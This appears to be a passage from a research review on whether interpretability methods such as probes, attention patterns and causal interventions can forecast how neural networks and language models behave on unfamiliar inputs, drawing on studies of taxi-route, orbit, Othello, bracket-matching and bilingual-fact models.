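|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
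| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, next-latent prediction | 99.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The first column may underrate the shortest-path network, because a trained probe read position from it much more accurately than the averaging method did. But the teleportation edit also worked poorly on this network, so it seems to make less use of any map it has.

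### Consequences for the third premise

The third premise requires a model to keep a coherent state off-distribution and to use it. Comparing taxi networks trained on different data supports a link between the map and robust behaviour, since the networks trained on random walks had far better maps and handled detours far better. The amount of training doesn't explain this, because the noisy-shortest-path network processed more tokens in total than the large random-walk one. But training on random walks may have both improved the map and made detours familiar, so the comparison can't show how much of the robustness came from the map.

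The link between map quality and reliable routes is weaker among the random-walk networks. The small network had a map comparable to the large one's and was somewhat worse at predicting where streets lead, yet its routes were more reliable. It got its position wrong about a third as often, possibly because it trained for six times as long. The large network had a nearly complete map but still made an illegal move in one out of twelve difficult rides.

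The failures came mainly from errors in building the state rather than in using it. When Beckmann and colleagues pushed the activations towards a wrong intersection, the network made illegal moves in up to 48 per cent of cases, and every one of those moves was legal at the wrong intersection. The network therefore still produced moves that matched its state, even when the state was wrong. An observer who knew which wrong intersection the state represented could often predict the illegal moves. This is harder for silent slips, in which several wrong intersections contribute at once. The illegal move was permitted at the most active of these intersections 55 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for a random intersection.

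An observer without access to the activations can still forecast when illegal moves are more likely. The rate of illegal moves was about 150 times higher with the farthest goals than with the nearest, and the observer can work out a goal's distance from a street plan. But even with the farthest goals, more than 99 per cent of moves were legal, so the observer could not say which move would fail. Beckmann and colleagues also found these patterns by studying failures that had already happened. Their experiment with moved destinations comes closest to testing a forecast, because compression fell, as their account implied it would.

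Manhattan is unusually easy to test because it has a fixed list of intersections, every legal move has one known result, and a computer can check each route against the true map. The researchers could therefore measure a direction for every possible position and calculate at each step how far the network's state was from the right one. A general-purpose language model has no such list of states, so even if an observer found an accurate map of one domain inside it, it would be much harder to measure how reliably the model tracks its position on that map.

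## Whether a learned structure carries over to new tasks

The taxi networks had only one task, naming the next turn. When a detour took them off-distribution, they could still update the taxi's position and choose among the legal moves. A new task is a harder shift than a new input, because the old procedure no longer gives the answer. Suppose someone fine-tunes a taxi network on a few examples to say whether the taxi is north of Central Park. The network may represent the taxi's position exactly but learn to base its answer on something else, such as how many recent moves went north. The second premise of the argument for predictability, that a model computes its outputs from its representation, can therefore hold for one task and fail for another.

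### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a learned structure carries over to new tasks. A small dataset doesn't determine how to treat every other input, so any learning system has to extrapolate. Its inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others. If a network has learned the state of a domain, it should tend to extrapolate using rules that depend on that state. The researchers check this by training the network on many small, made-up tasks.

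Their simplest domain is a line of positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), lead author Keyon Vafa compares it to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves. The frog starts on pad 1, and a network learns to predict its calls. The probe then has four steps:

1. Give each pad a random label, 0 or 1. Any sequence of calls that ends on a pad gets that pad's label.
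2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Have this copy label other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all, and compare the answers.

The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on pad 2. A network that relies on the frog's position should give both sequences the same label in every repetition, whatever that label is. The sequences "right" and "right, right" end on different pads, so their labels should differ in about half the repetitions.

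Let m_D(x) be the network's answer to input x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and φ(x) the true state that x leads to. The function 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The two scores are

R-IB = E[ 1( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) ) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) ) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

where E is the average over datasets and pairs of inputs. In words, R-IB measures whether the network *respects* states: how often it gives the same answer to two inputs that lead to the same state. D-IB measures whether it *distinguishes* states: how often it gives different answers to two inputs that lead to different states. A network that always answers 0 gets a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero, so neither score is enough alone. Because random labels agree half the time, even a perfect learner would have an unscaled D-IB of only 0.5. The researchers rescale both scores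 so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

The networks scored well with two or three pads, but their scores fell as the line grew. With five pads, a transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and updates a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both networks' top predictions for the next call were always legal, so their original task did not reveal this difference.

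### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler's ellipses predicted where the planets would be, but only Isaac Newton's laws also applied to cannonballs and tides. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained on orbits would learn anything like Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, so they accounted for almost all the variation in the true positions. For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets had not moved.

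In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These vary continuously, so the researchers replaced the random labels with random linear functions of the state. They compared the network's answers with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

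The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which follows

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Its predictions were poor even for our own solar system. After further fine-tuning on thousands of other systems, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the data, on five samples of its predictions. Each sample stood for a different set of galaxies, and each gave a different formula. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). An oracle that simply looked up the two most similar known states gave the correct law for all five samples.

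Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, all five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network. Its errors may be too irregular for any short formula, in which case the search would return a different bad fit each time. Under either explanation, someone who knew Newton's law and the network's record at predicting orbits would have made confident but wrong forecasts, and a formula fitted to one sample would not have helped predict the next.

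In a smaller trial, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received an orbit with ten force values and had to supply the other 440. Most of the results were poor. The prompt did not say that the values were forces, so the models may have learned the law of gravitation but failed to apply it here.

### Othello boards with the same legal moves

The results for Othello were more complicated. The table compares a transformer pretrained on Othello games with one that started from random weights. The last three columns show each model's accuracy after training on new questions about the board.

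| Transformer | R-IB | D-IB | Which colour has more discs? | Does Black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | Does Black have more discs on the edge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pretrained | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% | 85.5% | 96.7% |
| Pretrained on games | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% | 96.5% | 99.6% |

Pretraining made the transformer worse at distinguishing boards in the probe. Vafa and colleagues divided the pairs of different boards into those with the same legal moves and those with different ones. D-IB was lower for pairs with the same legal moves (0.46) than for the rest (0.63), and the other four types of network showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the resulting boards were often wrong but still had exactly the right legal moves. Grouping states by their legal moves helped the taxi network recover from errors, but it hurts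 performance on tasks that depend on other features of the board. It also makes the failures partly predictable, because an observer can work out which boards have the same legal moves.

Yet pretraining clearly helped with all three new questions. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores do better on these questions, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but pretraining improved the transformer's accuracy without improving its probe scores. This may be because the probe gives unrelated labels to boards that differ by a single disc. A network with a good record of each square could easily learn to count discs, but it might struggle to learn arbitrary labels for whole boards from 100 examples. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence about tasks in which similar boards have similar answers.

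### Missing structure and unused structure

A more general objection is that fine-tuning tests what a network can easily relearn rather than what it already contains. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in whatever way reduces the error, which may bypass a good internal record. The editing experiments showed that networks trained on Othello use a record of the board to choose moves, so a low D-IB can't mean that they lack one.

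*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) shows how much transfer depends on the fine-tuning task. Park trained a transformer on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two of them or the angle formed by three. The training data contained no coordinates, but the network's activations came to resemble a world map. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one task that included them. Fine-tuning on the distance task did not help the network with the new cities on any other task, while fine-tuning on the angle task helped on all of them. Both experiments started with the same map, so a failure to transfer after fine-tuning does not show that a network has no map.

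For the orbits, however, the network seems to have lacked the structure itself. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. It receives each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and each token starts training with a random list of numbers, so neighbouring positions are initially unrelated. After training, the best linear fit predicted position from these lists with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared in them as four fuzzy clouds. Calculating the force requires the distance between two bodies, which the network can't work out reliably without accurate positions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store accurate positions in some nonlinear form.

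They then trained networks on continuous coordinates, adding noise to make the networks more robust to their own errors. Networks given a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse to it and continued the curve, as Kepler would have. Those given only the last few positions represented the force instead, as Newton would have. Both methods predict orbits, but only the second computes the quantity that the force task requires. Knowing that a network predicts orbits well isn't enough to tell which method it uses.

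Vafa and colleagues partly answer the objection by pointing out that developers use pretrained networks as starting points for new tasks, so how a network behaves after fine-tuning matters whatever it contains. The amount of fine-tuning also made little difference. As it increased from 10 to 500 steps, the Othello transformer's R-IB fell from 0.78 to 0.71 and its D-IB rose from 0.59 to 0.63. The probe is therefore better evidence about what a network will do with a new task than about what it represents.

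### A map that the model doesn't use

Language models can also fail to use a structure when their weights stay fixed. Lepori and colleagues found that models encoded a hidden grid of words from a random walk but struggled to use it. They call such a representation inert.

Four open-weight models reliably named a possible next word when the walk appeared as the beginning of their own reply. They struggled when the same walk appeared in the user's message and they had to start a new reply before continuing it, even though their activations reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

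The models did worse when they had to find the word two steps away after seeing a few examples of the rule. Even on a four-by-four grid, one of the easier settings, they were right only about 40 per cent of the time. When the researchers listed the coordinates of every word instead, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so those models could learn the rule. The activations for the words also matched the grid less well in the examples, where the models needed it, than in the walk.

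GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, two model families from 2025 that could write out their reasoning before answering, had some success when the words lay along a line but failed almost completely on grids. The Gemini models scored close to 100 per cent when the prompt stated the grid outright. Lepori and colleagues also put solved examples at the start of the prompt for the open-weight models. This didn't help much, though Matsutani and colleagues got better results from a similar change.

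### Counting pulleys

A model may also answer a new kind of question with a rule of thumb that only looks like an understanding of the situation. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave four language models from 2023 and 2024 the drawing code for pulley systems and asked them to estimate each system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. The models were right 23 to 26 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among the five possible values. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys, which is a reasonable rule of thumb because systems with more pulleys often have a greater advantage.

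The researchers then showed the models pairs of systems with equal numbers of pulleys, only one of which worked. When the parts of the other lay scattered at random, the models picked the working system 81 per cent of the time. When the other system looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight, the two models still available for testing were right 51 per cent of the time. The models seem to have detected disorder without computing how force travels through the ropes.

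Someone who knew about the pulley counting could have predicted that the models would fail on the connected systems. Predicting individual estimates would have been much harder, because the number of pulleys, the true answer and five other features of the drawings together explained only 4 to 35 per cent of the variation in the models' estimates. All four models are several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current models understand pulleys.

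### Facts that cross between languages

The best evidence that a representation can be used to predict transfer comes from small bilingual models. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 2 million weights on invented facts about where and when people were born and died. They wrote the facts in two artificial languages, each a set of sentence templates. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. Every model recalled more than 99 per cent of facts in the language in which it had learned them, but the models' accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 per cent.

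The difference depended on whether a model represented a fact in the same way in both languages. The researchers measured this with a unification score,

U = E[ sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X) ],

where X and Y are the activations for sentences that state the same fact in different languages, sim is their average similarity, and E is the average over facts. A score near 1 means that changing the language makes little difference. The score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy across languages. The researchers could calculate it from the training examples alone, and it was about as good at picking out the best models as a small test of recall across languages.

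This is close to the kind of forecast the argument for predictability requires, since the observer measures a representation and forecasts behaviour on questions that nobody has asked yet. But the forecast is of average accuracy, not of which facts a model will get wrong. The models also differed in how many facts they had seen in both languages, which was strongly correlated with accuracy too, so the score may add less to the forecast than its own correlation suggests.

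Blum and colleagues also changed how well facts transferred between languages. Models tended to keep the languages separate when the language was easy to recognise and helped predict the answer, as when Spanish texts mention more Spanish cities. Writing one language in capitals made the two easier to tell apart and reduced transfer. Making each answer equally common in both languages increased transfer, without adding any facts that appeared in both. Even within one model, transfer was perfect for years but not for cities.

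Results from larger models are a reason for caution. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an English model that was trained further on Persian text. In the strictest test, the researchers removed from the Persian text every mention of the people and things the facts were about, and few facts transferred. A strong presence in the English data was "necessary but not sufficient" for transfer. Someone who had tested the model only in English would have greatly overestimated its knowledge in Persian.

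### Simulating unfamiliar rooms

Fine-tuned language models can also apply what they learned to places that were not in their training data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, to simulate text environments in which an agent types an action and the model describes the result. In a simulated household, both models predicted the exact response more than 99 per cent of the time.

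The researchers then tested the models on new layouts and new types of room. They let agents carry out tasks inside the simulation, replayed the agents' actions in the real environment, and divided the success rate of the replays by the agents' success rate when working there directly. This ratio averaged between 0.94 and 0.97, so plans that worked in the simulation usually worked in the real environment too. But the ratio compares total successes, and different attempts may have succeeded in each case. The prompt also listed the contents of every room, including those of closed cupboards. The models therefore had to apply familiar rules to a state they were given, which is easier than working out the state themselves.

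The results were worse where the prompt could not describe the whole environment. In a simulated online shop, the ratio averaged 0.67 for one model and 0.76 for the other. With one agent, it rose from 0.56 to nearly 1 when the simulation started from real search results. Unfamiliar behaviour also lowered the ratio. In a simulated science laboratory, a model trained only on GPT-4o's actions had a ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Training on actions from four agents raised this to 0.81.

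Besides new rooms, which are new inputs to the same task, Li and colleagues also tried a new task. They first trained a model to predict what would happen in an environment, and then trained it to act there. In both the household and the laboratory, it was more successful than a model that had skipped the first stage. This suggests that learning about the consequences of actions helped it choose them, although it had also received more training.

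### Checking before relying on transfer

The successes and failures fit the idea that a structure carries over when the new task uses the same representation as the old one. Neither accuracy on the old task nor a readable map establishes that the tasks share a representation, so an observer has to show this for each new task. One way is to compare representations, as Blum and colleagues did. Park found that such a comparison can help even before fine-tuning. He trained separate networks on single tasks, and when two tasks' representations were more similar, the new cities tended to carry over better between those tasks in the main network. The relationship was noisy, so the comparison could guide testing, but testing would still be necessary.

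Another way to check is to intervene causally on the fine-tuned model. If editing the state doesn't change the answers to the new task, a forecast based on that state has no support, even if the model did well before. Sometimes a simpler check is enough. It was possible to see before fine-tuning that the orbit network recorded positions poorly, which would have been a reason not to expect accurate forces.

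## Several rules fit the same data: reading which one was learned

An observer who has found a model's internal state and checked that the model uses it for the task still needs the rule that maps that state to an output in order to forecast the output. The fourth premise of the argument for predictability is that the observer can know this rule beforehand. The model's past answers may not reveal it, because several rules can agree on every familiar input and differ on new ones. Researchers have therefore tried to read the rule from inside the model.

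### Equal scores, different rules

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On test pairs similar to the training data, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. The paper then tested them on pairs whose second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the sentences share their words will classify it as an implication. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

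The copies differed only in the random starting weights of their final part and the random order of the fine-tuning data. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among them, one that used syntax and one that more or less ignored word order. It adds that later researchers recovered almost the same two groups from the weights. Within a group, these researchers could move gradually from one copy's weights to another's without passing through much worse models, but they couldn't do this between groups. So the copies differed internally in a way that matched their rules, although the familiar test didn't show it.

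D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training is underspecified if it can produce models that do equally well on familiar data but follow different rules elsewhere. A larger test of the same kind can't show which rule a model learned, because the rules give the same answers on all of it. The sorting networks are another example, since they learned one of two procedures depending on their starting weights.

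Newer training methods can make the problem worse. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), researchers trained small transformers to write out the steps of a calculation, then gradually removed the written steps so that the networks had to do them internally. Networks that managed this on familiar inputs often failed off-distribution, and succeeded there much less often than networks that still wrote out their steps.

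### Two rules for a string of brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a case of underspecification on purpose. They trained small transformers to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols of a string, and c(j) the number of closing ones. Two rules might decide whether a string of n symbols is valid:

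- **Counting:** the totals are equal, so o(n) = c(n).
- **Nesting:** the totals are equal, and closing brackets are never ahead on the way, so o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

Take the string `())(()`, which has three brackets of each kind.

| Read so far | `(` | `()` | `())` | `())(` | `())((` | `())(()` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening minus closing | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The totals are equal, so the string is valid under the counting rule. It is invalid under the nesting rule, because its first three symbols include more closing brackets than opening ones. The researchers left all strings like this out of the training data. Half the training strings were properly nested, like `(()())`, and the other half had unequal totals, like `((()((`, so both rules give every training string the same label.

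The researchers trained 270 networks with one, two or three layers, and each labelled at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly. They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal totals but improper nesting. A network's score was the share it rejected, so a network that followed the counting rule would score 0 per cent and one that followed the nesting rule would score 100.

When the researchers plotted the networks by their answers, one cluster near 0 per cent and another with high scores appeared, as expected. They also found a third cluster of 18 networks, which all scored about 55 per cent. These networks gave nearly identical answers, which showed that they were following a rule rather than guessing. The score alone could not have shown this. They accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise, and they scored about 55 per cent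 because about that share of the new strings started with a closing bracket.

Testing the finished networks on familiar strings could not have revealed this rule, because the networks didn't follow it there. The rule accepts every properly nested string, but it also accepts about half of those with unequal totals, so it would have been right only about 75 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the first-symbol rule early in training and later learned to override it, but only on strings like those in the training data. Many other one-layer networks seem to have gone through a similar phase before ending up with counting.

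Three things affected which rule a network followed:

- **Depth.** One-layer networks never learned nesting. Two-layer networks tended towards it, and three-layer networks varied most.
- **Weight decay.** This training setting keeps pulling the weights towards zero. It made counting more common in networks with one or three layers and nesting more common in those with two. All 18 first-symbol networks had one layer and no weight decay.
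- **Random seed.** Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the training data, could change the score by more than 90 percentage points.

Li and colleagues interpret the clusters as evidence that networks either follow a rule or don't. This seems too strong for the deeper networks. About 130 of the 180 networks with two or three layers scored between 10 and 90 per cent, and only three networks followed the nesting rule on every new string. An observer who knew the closest rule for each of the deeper networks would still mispredict many individual strings for most of them.

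The second group of models, 79 transformers with about 19 million weights each, was closer to ordinary language models. They were trained to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and in the training data these were always the same word. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main one gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences and differed essentially only in their random seeds, but on new sentences they too split into a group for each rule.

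### Reading the rule from attention

Li and colleagues wanted to forecast each network's rule without showing it any new strings. When a network reaches the end of a string, each of its attention heads gives every earlier symbol a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from that position. In some heads, the weights followed the nesting. They were high at exactly the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point, or at exactly the other positions. In `())(()`, a head of the first kind would give a high weight only to the third symbol. Training strings with unequal totals often contain such positions too, so the researchers could look for these heads using only familiar data. They counted a head if it showed the pattern on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

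They then predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule if it had at least one such head. Among networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings, as predicted. But only 68 per cent of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head, so the lack of one was weaker evidence that a network would not follow the rule.

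These figures come from the same networks the researchers found the pattern in. For a fairer test, they made forecasts for networks they had set aside and measured the forecasts by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the observer uses | New networks, known settings | New networks, new settings |
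|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Whether any head follows the nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

A network's settings give a better forecast than its attention heads if an observer has already seen how networks with the same settings behave. For a new combination of depth and weight decay, the settings are almost useless, but the heads still help. General attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight and how much attention falls near the end of the string, worked slightly better than the pattern the researchers had interpreted, even though these statistics involve no idea of nesting. Using them requires many networks whose rules are already known.

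Forecasts for the question-forming models were less impressive. The researchers looked for heads that attended to the main auxiliary just before the model wrote its question, and 59 of the 79 models had one. Of those 59, 76 per cent mostly moved the main auxiliary on new sentences. Among all the models that mostly moved it, 85 per cent had such a head. These figures mean that about 53 of the 79 models mostly moved the main auxiliary. Forecasting that every model would do so would have been right 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for a forecast based on the heads.

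### Heads that work against the rule they predict

A head can predict which rule a network learned without helping to carry it out. Li and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that disables part of a network, to test whether the networks needed their attention patterns. They made every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but the effect on new strings depended on the type of head.

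Some heads always attended more to positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones so far. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, as one would expect if the heads helped to detect improper nesting. Other heads attended more to those positions only if closing brackets still outnumbered opening ones at the end of the string, and otherwise attended more to the remaining positions. The new strings all contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so these heads mostly drew attention away from the evidence of improper nesting. Networks with such heads followed the nesting rule more after the ablation. The presence of these heads still predicted that a network would follow the rule, even though the heads themselves worked against it. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or that they help on familiar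 strings and malfunction on new ones.

However, the researchers had sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings, which an observer making a forecast would not have seen. When they sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. About a quarter of the heads of the second type also changed their behaviour on new strings, favouring the positions with closing brackets ahead. So the heads an observer would use for a forecast mostly seem to support the rule.

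The question-forming models give simpler evidence that a head can predict which rule a model learned without being necessary for applying that rule. Disabling the heads that attended to the main auxiliary changed the average score on new sentences by less than one percentage point, and all the models still scored perfectly on familiar ones. Other parts of the model may have taken over, so this doesn't prove that the heads normally do nothing.

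### Forecasting whether an answer is right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which answers from one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would be right when they changed the prompt. Their methods apply when researchers already know roughly how the model solves a task.

In one task, the model must say whether a price lies in a range, for example whether $9 is between $5 and $8. Earlier research found that a language model can solve this with two checks: whether the price is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound. The answer is "yes" only if both are true.

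The first step is to find where the model stores each check. The researchers take two prompts that the model answers correctly, called the base and the source, and replace part of the base's activations:

h′ = h_base + Π(h_source − h_base)

Here h stands for the activations at one point in the network, and Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies along a few chosen directions. A program adjusts these directions until the base's answer changes as it should. Suppose the base is the $9 item, which fails the upper check, and the source is a $12 item that passes both checks for a range from $10 to $15. Copying the result of the upper check from source to base should change the base's answer from "no" to "yes".

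Now suppose the prices are in pounds instead of dollars, and the model says "yes" to an item for £6 in a range from £5 to £8. **Counterfactual simulation** works as follows:

1. Save the part of the activations that stores the upper check for the £6 item.
2. Copy it into the model's runs on familiar prompts that it answers correctly, such as the $9 item.
3. Work out what each run should now answer. The model's "yes" implies that the upper check was true, so the answer for the $9 item should become "yes".
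4. Measure how reliably this happens, and do the same for the lower check. The more reliably the expected answers appear, the more likely the original "yes" is to be right.

**Value probing** uses the same locations but needs no copying at the forecasting stage:

1. Collect familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, and note whether each check is true or false.
2. Train a classifier to read this from the part of the activations that stores the check.
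3. Apply it to the £6 prompt. If it is confident, forecast that the model's answer is right. If it is close to undecided, forecast that the answer is wrong.

Both methods measure whether the model has a clear internal state of the usual kind. Similarly, a weak position signal in the taxi network warned of illegal moves. But a state can be clear and still be wrong, so if the model clearly stored "below the upper bound" for a £9 item, its wrong "yes" would look reliable under either method. The carry-dropping machine from the beginning would be just as hard to catch if it always stored a clear zero where the carry should be.

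Huang and colleagues used five tasks: checking the price ranges, picking the name that occurs only once in a sentence, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction not to reveal anything about the Harry Potter books. They changed each task in two ways and measured AUC-ROC, here the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. The table covers seven of the ten changes and compares the two methods with the model's own confidence (the probability it gives to its answer) and with an ordinary probe trained on right and wrong answers at the end of the prompt. Where the researchers tried several versions of a method, the table shows the best.

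| Change to the task | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: another currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Cities: another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities: misleading examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exams: a misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
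| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and it improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. It did better mainly because it kept working when the prompt changed. On familiar price questions, the ordinary probe did better, scoring 0.955 against 0.907, but a new currency symbol reduced the probe's score to 0.627. Value probing was less consistent and sometimes did worse than confidence. The causal methods also had little or no advantage on exam questions. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions range from law to algebra, so the only mechanism they share is choosing among lettered options.

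The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes the scores look more useful than they would be in practice. With the new currency symbol, for example, the model was still right 91 per cent of the time. At that rate, a threshold that flagged 80 per cent of the wrong answers and 20 per cent of the right ones would flag 72 wrong answers and 182 right ones out of 1,000, so most of the warnings would be false alarms.

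The changes are also milder than those in other experiments on off-distribution behaviour. Huang and colleagues define a shift relative to how the model solves the task, not to its training data. A pound sign counts as a shift because it makes the model less accurate, even though the model must have seen many pound signs in training.

### Whether a forecast needs causal features

Huang and colleagues conclude that the features that help produce an answer are the most reliable for forecasting whether it is right. Li and colleagues use attention patterns to forecast a network's rule, without requiring that the network itself use those patterns. These findings are compatible because the two studies differed in what changed between the evidence and the forecast.

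Li and colleagues used known networks to make forecasts about other networks trained in similar ways. Such forecasts can rely on a side effect of learning a rule, as long as the side effect also accompanies the rule in the new networks. Huang and colleagues used the same network with different prompts. A new prompt can change many activations that have nothing to do with the answer, and an ordinary probe may have relied on any of them. The activations that determine the answer are more likely to remain correlated with it.

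A test on code suggests that this advantage is less general than it seemed. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then judge whether each was correct. They used both of Huang and colleagues' causal methods to predict when these judgments were right, and then changed the programming language. For Qwen3-Coder, the AUC-ROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 for an ordinary probe, but only from 0.76 to 0.73 for each causal method. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative.

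The forecasts did worse when the kind of programming problem changed. Campos and colleagues trained the forecasts for Qwen3-Coder on competition-style puzzles and applied them to practical tasks that use software libraries. All the trained methods, including the causal ones, scored between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Part of the earlier success came from recognising problems on which the model tends to misjudge programs. When the researchers compared only verdicts about the same problem, the trained methods for Qwen3-Coder scored about 0.62 after a change of language.

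The same experiments show that activations can control whether the model says "correct" or "incorrect" without helping to forecast whether it is mistaken. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the located part of the activations from one run to another produced the intended verdict more than 90 per cent of the time, but value probing there scored only 0.52 to 0.58 after a change of language, no better than with randomly chosen directions. Value probing did better in two earlier layers, where copying worked only 54 to 64 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues had found a similar limit in Llama, where some early representations strongly affected the answer but didn't help to forecast errors.

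Interventions can still help someone work out a general rule. *PatternMiner* (2026) showed two AI agents the same predictions from a small network trained on an algebra problem. One agent also saw how the predictions changed when the researchers copied an attention head's output from one example to another. Each agent then wrote a rule for modifying examples to make a certain quantity positive. The rule from the agent that had seen the interventions worked for 214 of 249 new pairs, compared with 174 for the other agent's rule. However, the researchers tested the rules against the mathematics, not the network's behaviour.

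Comparing whole circuits may help choose between models. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, studied 48 image classifiers on photographs, sketches and other styles of picture. For each class, such as dogs, they extracted the circuit a classifier used in each style. A classifier scored well if its dog circuit was similar across styles and different from its circuits for other classes. The ranking by this score correlated at 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy in a style left out of training, compared with 0.58 for a common measure that compares activations. The score predicts which classifier will be more accurate overall, but not which pictures a classifier will get wrong, and nobody has yet shown that it works as well for language models.

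### What the observer must already know

Li and colleagues had to think of the nesting rule before they could look for heads that follow the nesting. They had not thought of the first-symbol rule, and they discovered it only by testing networks on new strings. If an observer can list the candidate rules, trying an input on which the rules give different answers, such as `())(()`, is usually easier than reading attention. Reading the rule from attention is more useful when the observer can't construct such an input, or when trying it would be dangerous.

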